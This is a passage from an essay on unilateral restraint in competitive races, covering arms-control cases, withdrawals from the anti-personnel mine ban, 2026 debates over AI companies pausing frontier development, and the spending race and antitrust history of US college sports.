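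The 1991 exchange was fast, but because nobody wrote down numbers or sent inspectors, neither government could verify what the other had destroyed. Russia now has several times as many short-range nuclear weapons as the United States. Destroying warheads was hard to reverse, but either side could return stored weapons to service.

Gorbachev's response to Bush is the best example of a rival following a first step, and it counts against the claim that this never happens. It is also an unusually easy case. Germany had reunified, so nuclear shells with a range of a few miles would have landed on a friendly country. Bush's advisers feared what would happen to Soviet warheads as the republics broke away, and Gorbachev's generals wanted the same warheads back under central control. Each side would probably have been better off withdrawing most of these weapons even if the other had not, in which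 case there was no dilemma. Bush's announcement mattered because it gave Gorbachev, who had little power left, a reason to act at once and political cover for doing so.

### The mine ban

A country sometimes joins many others in holding back while the rival it fears most does not. The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. More than 160 states joined it, but Russia, the United States, China, India and Pakistan did not. Finland, which shares a border of about 1,340 kilometres with Russia, did not join until 2012, and Poland ratified the treaty the same year. Each then destroyed about a million mines.

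In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces should be free to use whatever they might need to defend the alliance's eastern edge. Finland followed in April. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that the country faced no immediate threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous situation. President Alexander Stubb said that Russia was an aggressive neighbour that had never joined the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. All five countries promised to keep respecting the laws of war.

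The treaty allows a state to leave on six months' notice. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Ukraine, already at war and heavily mined by Russia, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no rule allowing suspension.

The five states changed course because facing Russia without mines had come to look worse. A loss of assurance cannot explain the change, since they knew when they joined that Russia was keeping its mines. As long as an invasion seemed unlikely, a state could give up a weapon that mostly kills and maims civilians, gain some standing abroad and lose almost nothing. The full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made an attack easier to imagine, and the fighting there showed how much minefields can slow an army, so S fell below P in the payoff tables.

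Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty, so the threat from Russia did not lead all its neighbors in the treaty to withdraw. Opponents of withdrawal, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, doubt that anti-personnel mines add much to a modern army with drones and artillery. They also worry that if states abandon the ban when they feel threatened, it will protect people only where they need it least. The five states left because they thought restraint might harm them, although as far as anyone can tell, their years of restraint have cost them only the price of new mines.

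### AI companies in 2026

Companies that build the most capable AI systems had the same argument this year. In July, more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition asking the American government to support an international way of slowing development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signatories said competition kept any company from slowing down alone.

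In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) opposes the view that a company worried about AI should "stop unilaterally" and raise the alarm whether or not it expects the race to continue. He would most like a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be as far ahead as they can and to agree on a pause among themselves. They would use their lead, which a company that stops now will not have, to work on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

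Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks this refutes only the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes conditional restraint, in which a company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if no other company does the same. One company can also define a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. But he concedes that to carry out this plan, the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had responded, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

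Others deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a world in which nobody builds superhuman AI scores 0, winning the race safely scores 1, losing it to a rival whose AI is safe scores −1, and a catastrophe scores −9. Suppose also that any such AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. Building it alone is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so a company that was sure its rival had stopped would stop too. If the rival is going to build anyway, staying out is worth −2.6 and racing, with an even chance of winning, is worth −1.8. Each company does best by matching its rival, which makes the race a stag hunt. With these scores, it becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) similarly argue that mutual restraint is the rational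 choice for both the United States and China.

The argument does not show that a company should stop first. By the formula given earlier, a company with these payoffs should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 44 per cent chance that its rival will too. If it also thinks its rival's AI is twice as likely as its own to cause a catastrophe, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. Each company can easily believe that about the others. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this complaint about Alexander's fallback plan in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik 2026). He sees little practical difference between the plan and the cruder view that the good side must win, since under either, any side that thinks itself the good one should go faster.

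On 30 November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did slow down a little. It had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. Amodei did not make the delay depend on what rivals do. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he will extend it if safety has not improved enough by January, but that he still thinks stopping AI development is neither possible nor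 desirable. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors at least did not punish the company for the delay.

The forecaster Eli Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause first, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume slowly if that fails, which is Irving's idea applied to states. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished training one generation of models and would have been busy refining it anyway. American officials had asked the same thing about Soviet test halts, but they could detect an explosion, while outsiders have no comparable way to see a training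 run. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the same day, as Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but it is too early to say whether any rival will slow down in response.

### Who can afford to go first

Holding back did not lead to defeat for any of these states, partly because governments choose what to give up. Britain cut its programme when it was ahead, and Nixon gave up a weapon his advisers thought useless. A government that expected to be conquered for its restraint would not have tried it, so these cases cannot show what would have happened if one had.

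Ukraine comes closest to a case of one side disarming first. In 1994 it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for promises from Russia, the United States and Britain to respect its borders. It sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine disarmed as part of a bargain rather than unilaterally, and it may never have been able to use the weapons, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. But many Ukrainians now regret the deal, and other governments have noticed what happened to Ukraine.

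| Case | Given up | Could it be reversed? | Rival's response | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1906–08 | Four of twelve planned large warships | Yes; Britain made up the number in 1909 | Germany built faster | Rival did not follow; race continued |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | All nuclear tests, by separate declarations | Yes, after months of preparation | The Soviets stopped too, then resumed without warning | Race continued; a small, temporary loss for the United States |
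| United States, 1963 | Atmospheric tests | Yes | The Soviets signed a partial ban | Race continued, underground |
| United States, 1969 | Biological weapons | Only over years | The Soviets signed a ban and secretly expanded | Rival did not follow; race continued, on one side |
| Soviet Union, 1985–87 | All nuclear tests | Yes | The United States kept testing | Rival did not follow; race continued |
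| United States, 1991 | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Partly | The Soviets announced similar cuts in eight days | None at the time; Russia later kept more |
| Mine-ban states bordering Russia, to 2025–26 | Anti-personnel mines | Yes, on six months' notice | Russia never joined | Rival did not follow; fear of loss, but no loss yet |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Six weeks or more of training one model | Yes | Not yet known | None so far |

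## The spending race in college sports

In most countries, a talented young footballer joins a professional club. In the United States, one who plays American football usually goes to university first and plays for its team, sometimes in front of 100,000 people. The first contest between American colleges was a rowing race between Harvard and Yale in 1852. Denhart, Villwock and Vedder call college sport "almost uniquely American" in *The Academic-Athletics Trade-off*. Many large universities are in towns with no professional team, so local people support the university's team, and graduates keep supporting it wherever they live. Television companies pay for the right to show the games. University presidents also see the teams as advertising to applicants, donors and the state politicians who set their universities' budgets.

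The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA) sets the rules and sorts colleges into divisions. The top division, Division I, has about 350 members. Its colleges belong to conferences, whose members play each other regularly and sell television rights together.

Every game has one winner, so if all the members of a conference double their budgets, they still win half their games against each other on average. In a paper for the Knight Commission, a private body that campaigns for reform of college sport, the economist Robert Frank (2004) described this as an arms race among athletic directors, in which the gains from outspending rivals cancel out. Until 2025 the rules stopped colleges from paying players directly, so colleges competed for players by spending on coaches, staff and buildings.

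### Where the money comes from

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates spending for Congress, analysed the accounts that colleges send to the NCAA. Its July 2026 report, *College Athletics*, found that Division I colleges spent $20.8 billion on sport in the 2023–24 academic year and generated $13.1 billion. Of 352 colleges, 330 (94 per cent) spent more than they generated, including 49 of the 69 "Power" colleges, GAO's term for those in the richest conferences.

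Generated revenue includes television rights, tickets, sponsorship, payments from the NCAA and conferences, and donations to the sports programme. It leaves out money from the college's general funds, student fees and direct grants from state governments.

| Colleges | Number | Median spending | Median generated revenue | Median gap | Share of funding from the college and student fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
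| Power | 69 | $167m | $134m | $15m | 11% |
| Others in the top tier of football | 61 | $49m | $17m | $27m | 52% |
| Second tier of football | 125 | $25m | $6m | $17m | 69% |
| No football in Division I | 97 | $23m | $4m | $18m | 76% |

Most colleges cover the gap with their own money, as they do for a library, so a college in the gap column is not necessarily in debt or in trouble. It may think a swimming team is worth having even though nobody pays to watch it. But students bear part of the cost. GAO estimates that the median college contributes between $3,200 and $10,800 per undergraduate over a four-year degree, depending on the group.

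If some donors would otherwise have given to the university's teaching, counting their donations as revenue makes the gap look too small. The accounts also leave out much of the cost of stadiums, because the facilities figure covers rent and debt payments but neither upkeep nor what a college could have earned on the money it put into a building. Orszag and Orszag (2005), in *The Physical Capital Stock Used in Collegiate Athletics*, estimated for the NCAA that facilities at colleges in the top tier of football cost an average of $24 million a year, nearly as much as the $27 million the colleges spent on running their teams. Only eight colleges in that tier answered the survey, so the estimate is rough.

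Texas, one of the richest programmes, spent $325 million in 2023–24 and took in $331.9 million, according to Front Office Sports' *Winning Comes at a Price*. The typical Power college, by contrast, has fallen further short of covering its spending. Over nine years, its spending rose by 81 per cent, while its generated revenue rose by 56 per cent and consumer prices by 31 per cent. The median gap between spending and generated revenue grew from $2.7 million to $15.2 million. Coaching costs rose by 82 per cent, and 90 per cent of Power colleges were also paying coaches or staff who no longer worked for them.

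All these figures predate 2025–26, when colleges began paying players directly. The first accounts covering that year are not due at the NCAA until January 2027, according to the Drake Group (2026), which campaigns for reform.

### Evidence that colleges react to each other

Rising budgets do not prove that there is a race. Universities are non-profits, and one theory holds that they spend whatever they can raise. On that view, spending on sport rose because broadcasters paid more to show it, and each college would have spent more even if its rivals had not.

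To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to find out whether one college's spending affects another's. Orszag and Orszag studied stadiums, using seat counts at every college in the top tier of football from 1991 to 2004. They found weak signs of a race within the major conferences. When the largest stadium in a conference grew by 10,000 seats, the others grew by about 500 on average. This result depended on how they handled small changes in the data, some of which may have been reporting errors.

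Hoffer, Humphreys and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in NCAA Athletic Spending*, found a stronger reaction in total budgets. They studied 207 public colleges from 2006 to 2011 and treated the members of each conference as rivals. When the other members spent 10 per cent more on average, a college spent about 3 per cent more, after allowing for its own donations, subsidies and broadcasting income. The link disappeared when they shuffled the colleges into imaginary conferences of twelve. It should have survived if a national rise in revenue had caused it.

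They also found support for the theory that colleges spend what they can raise. A college with 10 per cent more income from broadcasting and licensing spent about 3 per cent more on sport. Both explanations can be true, and GAO's later figures are consistent with that. The gap widened, and the Power colleges' universities raised their combined contributions from $445 million to $1.2 billion, which would not have happened if the colleges had spent only what sport brought in.

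The estimate may be too high despite the shuffle. Conferences, unlike random groups, bring together colleges of similar size, wealth and ambition, so two members may have similar budgets because they were always alike, with neither reacting to the other. Hoffer and colleagues could have allowed for this by comparing each college only with its own past. They chose not to, arguing that this method can remove a real link between neighbours along with a false one.

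Suppose one college in a conference of twelve cuts its budget by 10 per cent and keeps it there. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that each of the other eleven would cut by only about 0.4 per cent, so a president who hoped to lead the conference by example would see little response. But if each of the twelve had its own reason to spend 10 per cent more, their reactions to each other would push the increase to about 14.5 per cent.

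### What a win is worth

Whether a college loses by spending less depends first on whether spending more helps teams win. *The Empirical Effects of Collegiate Athletics* (Litan, Orszag and Orszag, 2003), a study for the NCAA, found that colleges that spent more on football in the 1990s did not win a larger share of their games or earn more after costs. But when Jonathan Orszag and Mark Israel updated the study in 2009 with newer data, they found that an extra $1 million in spending on the football team was associated with a winning percentage 6.7 points higher, or about 0.8 more wins a season.

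The second result does not show that the money caused the wins, because winning teams also attract money. The first result does not show that money is useless either. As Frank's argument implies, a college that raises its budget while its rivals raise theirs will win no more than before, and its accounts will look the same as if the spending had done nothing.

Anderson (2017), in *The Benefits of College Athletic Success*, used bookmakers' odds to estimate what a university gains from winning. Simply comparing winning colleges with losing ones would mislead, because a rich, popular university may have both a good team and many applicants. But when the odds give two teams the same chance of winning and one wins while the other loses, the difference in results is largely luck, so any later difference in applications or donations is probably an effect of winning.

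Anderson found that winning increases donations and applications, improves a university's academic reputation and raises the test scores of new students, but the effects are small. In an early draft, he estimated that one extra win in a season raised alumni donations to athletics by about $136,000 and applications by 135, or 1 per cent. It had no clear effect on donations for other purposes. A university whose team improved by five wins, about the difference between a poor season and a good one, could expect 5 per cent more applications. He found little evidence that these effects lasted beyond the following year.

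Combined with Orszag and Israel's estimate, these figures mean that $1 million spent on football would bring in about $109,000 in extra donations and 108 more applications. The donations would not cover the cost, so the college would also need more income from tickets and television, which it may get if the team becomes more popular. Frank's review of earlier studies had already concluded that any indirect benefits were "almost surely very small".

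Anderson's result still implies that a college that cut spending alone would lose some applicants and donors, because it would win fewer games. If every college cut together, the total number of wins would stay the same, and they would lose much less. According to *Big-time College Sports*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Frank thought the benefits would be just as large if every college halved its spending. That may be too strong, since some fans come for the quality of the play and might notice if coaches and training got worse. Anderson allows for this, and expects that if all the richest colleges spent more at once, each would gain less than his estimates suggest.

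### Whether a president can cut alone

For the Knight Commission's *Quantitative and Qualitative Research with Football Bowl Subdivision University Presidents* (2009), researchers telephoned 95 of the 119 presidents whose universities played in the top tier of football, then interviewed 22 of them at length. In the survey, 64 per cent thought their own sports programme was sustainable in its current form. Only 47 per cent thought so of most other colleges in their conference, and 23 per cent thought so of top-tier universities nationally.

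The survey asked presidents who thought their own programme unsustainable whether they could fix it on their own or whether all the top-tier colleges would have to change, and 82 per cent said all would have to change. This is the closest thing to a direct measure of the dilemma in college sport, but only about a third of the 95 presidents can have answered, so the 82 per cent is fewer than 30 people. The question covered both raising revenue and controlling costs, so presidents who said they could not fix the problem alone may have been thinking of either. The Knight Commission put a similar question to presidents who were confident about their own programme but not about others', and 80 per cent of them also thought all would have to change.

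The long interviews help explain why. According to the researchers, presidents felt acting unilaterally was "not an option" because of the benefits they saw in sport and the outside pressure to spend. Several said presidents had lost their jobs over athletics. Others described donors and trustees who wanted to win, and coaches with offers from elsewhere. One said of coaches' pay: "It's hard for me to explain these salaries, but I will pay them."

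The presidents were speaking to a body that wanted reform and could easily have blamed the system, so their less flattering answers about money are perhaps more telling. The most common wish in the interviews was for more revenue, ahead of cutting costs, changing the system or leaving it. More than 85 per cent thought other universities overpaid their football and basketball coaches, but 56 per cent opposed asking Congress for a law that would allow some control over coaches' pay. Some thought such a law politically impossible.

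Rich and poor colleges also disagreed about sharing money. Many of the richest universities were winning the spending race, though their presidents may have disliked it. Among presidents outside the richest conferences, 95 per cent wanted to study a new way of sharing the money from the most lucrative end-of-season games, compared with 33 per cent of those inside them.

Opinion may have shifted since 2009. Elon University Poll's *Division I Leaders Survey*, which the Knight Commission helped to design, questioned 376 presidents, athletic directors and other officials in the summer of 2025. Sixty per cent supported a federal law limiting what each college may spend on particular sports or types of cost, and 19 per cent opposed it. Only 26 per cent of those invited replied, and only 61 of the respondents were presidents, so the figures are not directly comparable with those of 2009.

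### Colleges that left

The University of Chicago is the best-known university to leave big-time football. It helped found the conference now called the Big Ten and won seven of its titles, the last in 1924. In 1935 Chicago's Jay Berwanger won the first Heisman Trophy, the award for the country's best college player. But the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, cared little for the game, and Chicago's academic demands made it hard to recruit good players while its rivals went on recruiting them. In 1939 the team lost 85–0 to Michigan and 61–0 to both Ohio State and Harvard.

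Hutchins had first proposed, in the *Saturday Evening Post* in December 1938, that a group of leading universities act together to take the money out of football, for example by cutting ticket prices to ten cents. They did not, and in December 1939 Chicago's trustees abolished the university's team.

That last season was a clear example of how a team that holds back alone loses on the field. Dropping football ended Chicago's losses. The university left the Big Ten in 1946 and Michigan State later took its place, so the race went on without it. Chicago remained one of the world's leading research universities, and in 1942 physicists built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of its unused football stadium. Undergraduate numbers fell sharply in the early 1950s, but it is hard to know whether dropping football contributed, because the university had also remade its degree and the neighbourhood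 around it was in decline. Football returned as a varsity sport in 1969, and the team now plays in Division III, where colleges give no athletic scholarships.

Chicago also gave up its share of the Big Ten's later television money. The median Power college received $33.4 million from media rights in 2023–24. But most Power colleges spent more on sports than their sports generated, so if Chicago had stayed in the conference, it probably would not have had any of that money left for academic work such as physics.

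Colleges that have moved down more recently were mostly struggling to keep up. Idaho moved its football team from the top tier to the second in 2018, after its conference decided to drop it, and has since reached the second-tier playoffs several times. The University of Hartford's board voted in 2021 to move from Division I to Division III, two months after its men's basketball team played in the national tournament for the first time. Consultants had estimated that the move would save about $9 million a year. Hartford lost its athletic scholarships, and some of its athletes left or sued, but it kept its teams. Saint Francis University in Pennsylvania announced the same move in March 2025, a week after its men's basketball team played in the tournament, and blamed the growing role of athlete pay and transfers in Division I.

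The University of Alabama at Birmingham tried to leave the spending race in December 2014, when its president, Ray Watts, closed the football team because of the cost. Players, students and local supporters protested, donors pledged millions of dollars, and within six months Watts reversed the decision. The team was playing again by 2017. University presidents had described this kind of pressure to the Knight Commission five years before the closure.

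Like governments, the college sports programmes with the most to lose are seldom the first to cut back, so none of these cases shows what would happen if a successful, popular programme halved its budget without moving to a lower level of competition.

### The Ivy League's joint limits

Eight old universities in the north-east instead agreed to restrain themselves. Brown, Columbia, Cornell, Dartmouth, Harvard, Pennsylvania, Princeton and Yale had fielded some of the country's strongest football teams before the game spread. In 1945 their presidents signed an agreement on football that ruled out athletic scholarships, limited financial help to athletes whose families needed it, and held players to the same academic standards as other students. The presidents later banned spring practice and postseason games, and in 1954 they extended the agreement to all sports.

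Chicago's players had faced opponents who were still recruiting hard. Ivy League teams mostly played one another under the same rules, so each could still expect to win about half of those games. The graduates of Harvard and Yale also care more about beating each other than about beating Alabama. Because the eight colleges competed largely with one another, they could gain from a limit that hundreds of other colleges had not signed. A similar agreement among a few colleges would not help a university whose fans mainly want a national championship, because it would still have to beat teams outside the group.

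Other features made the agreement easier to keep. The universities did not need sport to attract applicants. There were few of them, their presidents could change the rules by vote, and an athletic scholarship is hard to give in secret. Since the 1980s the league has also used a common formula, based on grades and test scores, to check that members are not admitting athletes with weak academic records.

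The members lost their national standing in football because of the agreement. In 1982 the league moved down to the second tier, where it remains, and until 2025 its champions could not enter the playoffs. The members still competed for athletes in ways the agreement did not limit, as the naval powers had done with cruisers. Harvard admitted about 86 per cent of its recruited athletes in the years covered by a later lawsuit over its admissions, compared with fewer than one in ten applicants overall. The richer members can also offer more generous help to families in need. In 2001 Princeton replaced student loans with grants, which its poorer rivals could not easily match.

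The Ivy League's members also chose not to pay players directly when the rules changed in 2025, although two former Brown basketball players had sued over the league's ban on athletic scholarships. Staying out of the spending race has become harder now that athletes can easily change universities. In 2024 Malik Mack left Harvard for Georgetown and Danny Wolf left Yale for Michigan, both after starring in Ivy League basketball. Any agreement among the eight universities doesn't limit what other schools can offer their players.

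## Agreements to limit college sports spending, and the courts

The Ivy League's eight presidents could restrain themselves because they were few and their teams mostly played one another. The NCAA's members have tried to assure one another of similar restraint through national rules, but there are hundreds of them, and they differ in wealth and in how much they care about football. Their first serious attempt, in 1948, collapsed because they would not punish one another. Most later attempts faced legal challenges, because an agreement to spend less is usually also an agreement to pay somebody less, which is hard to defend under American law.

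### The Sanity Code

After the Second World War, colleges bid for football players almost openly. According to TIME's *Sport*, a talented high-school halfback could cost as much as $10,000, and 61 colleges made offers to one teenager in Ohio. In January 1948 the NCAA's members wrote limits into their constitution, which people soon called the Sanity Code. A college could give an athlete free tuition and one free meal a day in season, and any job it found him had to be real. Coaches could not offer a player financial aid to recruit him. *Big Seven Schools Vote Against 'Sanity Code' At NCAA Dallas Meeting* (Marshall, 1951) describes a large exception for athletes with a B average, who could receive any amount.

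A committee of three ruled on complaints, but the only penalty was expulsion from the NCAA, which required a two-thirds vote at the annual convention. The committee examined 20 cases in its first year and sent seven to the convention of January 1950, according to *NCAA answers call to reform* (Brown, 1999). The NCAA had found violators largely by sending out questionnaires, which could catch only colleges that answered honestly. TIME joked that seven colleges were so annoyed that they told the truth. One of them, The Citadel, had already resigned because it refused "to lie to stay in the association".

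The convention voted 111 to 93 to expel the seven, 25 votes short of two thirds. Another 36 colleges ignored the roll call, but even if all of them had voted to expel, the total would have been 147 out of 240, short of the 160 needed. The Daily Tar Heel (1950) reported that more than 40 representatives had stood up at a meeting before the vote to say they would vote no, so the result was no surprise.

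Some of them objected to the penalty. Wiles Hallock, a former conference official, told the NCAA's newspaper that nobody wanted to expel a member, whatever it had done. Expulsion would also have hurt the colleges that voted for it, because many Southern members threatened to leave over the code. Others objected to the limits themselves. Southern colleges gave aid to athletes openly. Alumni groups were apparently providing "a good deal of aid", according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Ouster Vote Sets Future of NCAA, Says Executive* (1950), and the NCAA had no specific rule on their money. The code was therefore probably harder on colleges that paid players themselves than on those whose alumni paid them.

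A year later the members struck out the limit on aid by 130 votes to 60, three more than they needed. They kept the ban on recruiting with offers of money, but with no penalty for breaking it. At the same convention, as The Daily Tar Heel (1951) reported, they voted 161 to 7 to stop live television broadcasts of college football for a year, because they thought broadcasts reduced ticket sales. Members were willing to enforce that rule. When the University of Pennsylvania said it would keep televising its games, the NCAA declared it a member not in good standing, and several opponents threatened to cancel their games against it, a much easier punishment to impose than expulsion. Pennsylvania gave in.

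In the earlier example of ten colleges under a spending cap, a lone cheat gains about $8 million, and a penalty that nobody will vote for does nothing to deter it. The NCAA learned this quickly. It had punishments short of expulsion from 1952, according to Baylor University's *Baylor Football Recruitment and Scholarships in the 1950s*, and set up a Committee on Infractions in 1954. Its harshest penalty since then was to cancel Southern Methodist University's 1987 football season because players had been taking money from boosters, a team's wealthy supporters. It has not cancelled the season of any other top-tier football team.

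The new system also enforced a looser limit. From 1956 a college could pay for an athlete's whole education, including board and lodging, whatever his grades or his family's income. The historian Victoria Jackson (2024) told Congress that many people at the time understood this as "pay for play". The limit lasted in roughly that form for more than half a century. Boosters slipped money to some players, and the NCAA punished the colleges it caught. But nearly every college worth playing for belonged to the NCAA, and a young football player who disliked the terms had nowhere else to go, because the professional league would not sign him until several years after he left school. The athletes whose pay was limited had no vote at the convention.

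### Three rulings on three limits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Judges treat a plain agreement to fix prices as illegal without asking whether it did any good. They apply a more lenient test, the "rule of reason", to sports leagues, because teams have to agree on some things, such as the length of a season, before they can sell anything. Under this test, the plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The league must then show that the agreement has benefits for competition that could justify the harm, and the plaintiff can then argue that a milder rule would do as well.

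The courts struck down the limit on television first. The one-year ban of 1951 had become a permanent plan that controlled how many games the networks could show and how often any team could appear. In 1981 the networks carried a game between Oklahoma and Southern California on more than 200 stations and one between The Citadel and Appalachian State on four, and all four colleges received the same fee. Oklahoma and Georgia sued, and in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. The plan acted as a cartel, raising the price of broadcasts and reducing their number. The NCAA argued that it protected ticket sales, but the Court answered that protecting one product by restricting a rival one was itself the harm. The NCAA also argued that the plan kept teams evenly matched, but the plan did not limit what a college could spend on football, so a rich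 college could still outspend its rivals.

Justice Byron White, a former star college player, dissented. He thought the plan discouraged colleges from turning football into a business, because a college that could not sell more games had less reason to buy better players. That is close to an argument for arms control, and later events partly support him. Colleges and conferences sold their own rights, many more games appeared on television, and conferences began to raid one another for members who would attract viewers. In *The Fix Ain't In*, the law professor Pamela Karlan argues that antitrust rulings have turned the biggest college sports into a multibillion-dollar business, and doubts that such a business fits the main work of a university. But viewers got the games they wanted, and the judges' job was to protect viewers.

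The second limit was the clearest case of restraint meant to save money. In 1991 the NCAA's members limited each Division I basketball team to one junior coach, paid no more than $16,000 a year. Several coaches sued, and in *Law v. NCAA* (1998) a federal appeals court ruled for them. The NCAA said that the rule kept a place open for beginners, but nothing in it stopped a college from hiring a veteran at that salary. The NCAA also said that the rule kept teams evenly matched, but a college could spend the money it saved on equipment or another coach's salary. The court accepted that colleges wanted to spend less but held that this was no defence, since otherwise any group of employers could agree to hold down wages. The NCAA later paid $54.5 million to settle the coaches' claims.

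The ruling was a serious setback for college presidents who wanted to end the spending race. Frank's case for a joint limit depends on rivals being able to save money without losing games, as do the replies of the presidents who said that all colleges would have to change together. The court treated that saving as the injury. Because of the ruling, colleges could not agree to limit coaches' pay without a law allowing it, which is why the Knight Commission asked presidents about such a law in 2009.

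The limit on what players could receive lasted longest, partly because the Supreme Court had praised amateurism in *Board of Regents* (1984). In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a unanimous Court struck down the part that restricted education-related benefits, such as computers, paid internships and graduate scholarships. Holden, Edelman and colleagues note in *Reimagining the Governance of College Sports After Alston* that it was the Court's first antitrust ruling on the NCAA since *Board of Regents*.

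The NCAA did not deny that its members had the power to hold athletes' pay below what competition would produce. It argued that fans valued amateur players, and that colleges had aims beyond money. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that the Court's 1984 remarks about amateurism were not a ruling on athletes' pay, and that the evidence did not show fans would leave if players got these benefits. He added that only Congress could exempt the NCAA from antitrust law because of those other aims.

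The ruling left the ban on straightforward pay in place because the athletes had not appealed that part. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the rest of the rules would probably fail too. The lower court's order applied only to national limits, so a single conference could still set its own. Judges are less worried when eight colleges agree to limit spending than when 350 do, because a player who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. But because players can leave, a single conference can't stop a national spending race.

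### The House settlement

In the summer of 2021, just after *Alston*, the NCAA dropped its ban on athletes selling the use of their "name, image and likeness", mostly in advertisements. Boosters soon formed groups called collectives, which paid players for endorsements of little commercial value. Alumni could now legally give players money, as they had once done in secret. Meanwhile, the swimmer Grant House had sued over the earlier bans, and the NCAA faced damages that could have ruined it.

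In June 2025 a federal judge, Claudia Wilken, approved a settlement under which the NCAA and the richest conferences would pay about $2.8 billion to past athletes over ten years. Each college could also pay its current athletes directly, up to a total of about $20.5 million in 2025–26, with the cap rising over time. The cap was set at 22 per cent of the average revenue that colleges in the richest conferences receive from sources such as television and tickets. It was the first cap on players' pay that a court had approved, and the athletes' own lawyers had agreed to it.

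The cap doesn't cover payments from a college's supporters, so the conferences set up the College Sports Commission to police outside deals. Athletes must report any deal worth more than $600. If the deal is with a booster group or another party close to the college, the commission checks whether the payer has a real business reason for it and whether the price is in line with what similar athletes get. If the commission rejects a deal, the athlete can go to arbitration.

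No exact figure exists for spending outside the cap, because the commission cannot see deals that nobody reports, but a rough estimate is possible for the top teams. In September 2026, *College sports bill inches ahead in the Senate* (Jalonick, 2026) reported football rosters with payrolls of $30 million. The cap covers all of a college's sports, and many colleges planned to give football about three quarters of it, or roughly $15 million. On that assumption, about half of a $30 million payroll comes from outside the cap. Even if a college spent its whole cap on football, a third of the payroll would still have to come from elsewhere.

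Some of that outside money may really be the college's. A company might pay a college $10 million a year for the right to sell its advertising. If the two agree that the company will instead pay the college $7 million and the players $3 million, the players get $3 million of the college's income without it counting towards the cap. The commission has to use a contract for a few advertisements to work out whether this has happened. The naval treaties that limited cruisers had a similar weakness, because cruisers were easy to count but hard to weigh.

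Enforcement was uncertain from the start. In November 2025 the commission asked colleges in the richest conferences to sign an agreement accepting its penalties and giving up the right to sue over them. The attorney general of Texas urged colleges there not to sign. The Sanity Code had the same problem, since a college that has not agreed to a punishment can contest it, and colleges can now do so in court.

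### The Protect College Sports Act

Congress can allow colleges to limit pay even if the courts will not. The Protect College Sports Act would write the settlement's cap into law, protect national rules on pay, eligibility and transfers from antitrust suits, and override conflicting state laws. The Senate passed it by 77 votes to 22 on 28 September 2026 (NPR, *The Senate passes the Protect College Sports Act*, 2026). Republicans voted 50 to 2 in favour and the Democratic caucus 27 to 20 (Saunders, *Protect College Sports Act Passed the Senate*, 2026).

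The bill's cap has large exceptions. In the August version, which the Knight Commission's *Protect College Sports Act of 2026 (S.4668)* (2026) summarises, a college could exceed the cap by up to $22.5 million to keep athletes who had already spent a season there, and by another $5 million for athletes in sports that make no money. These exceptions would raise the limit from $20.5 million to $48 million, more than a third of what the median college in the richest conferences generated from sport in 2023–24. That college was already about $15 million short of covering its costs, so the higher limit would hardly restrain it, though it would restrain a few very rich programmes.

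A higher limit gives colleges less reason to cheat, and the bill targets the most likely ways around it. A sponsor or advertising partner with ties to a college would have to certify that the money it pays an athlete is its own. The Senate Commerce Committee's draft *Protect College Sports Act of 2026* (2026) counts anyone who has given a college more than $50,000 over a lifetime as an associate of that college. The cap and the retention money would lapse when the settlement ends unless Congress voted to extend them.

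Limits on other kinds of spending are much weaker. Departments with budgets above $80 million could pay a coach more than $500,000 only out of sports revenue or donations, and the richest departments already have plenty of both. Gwen Moore, a Democrat from Wisconsin, has proposed an amendment to limit what coaches can earn, according to the House Rules Committee's *S. 4668* (2026). Congress could legalise the kind of limit that the court struck down in *Law*, but the Senate chose not to.

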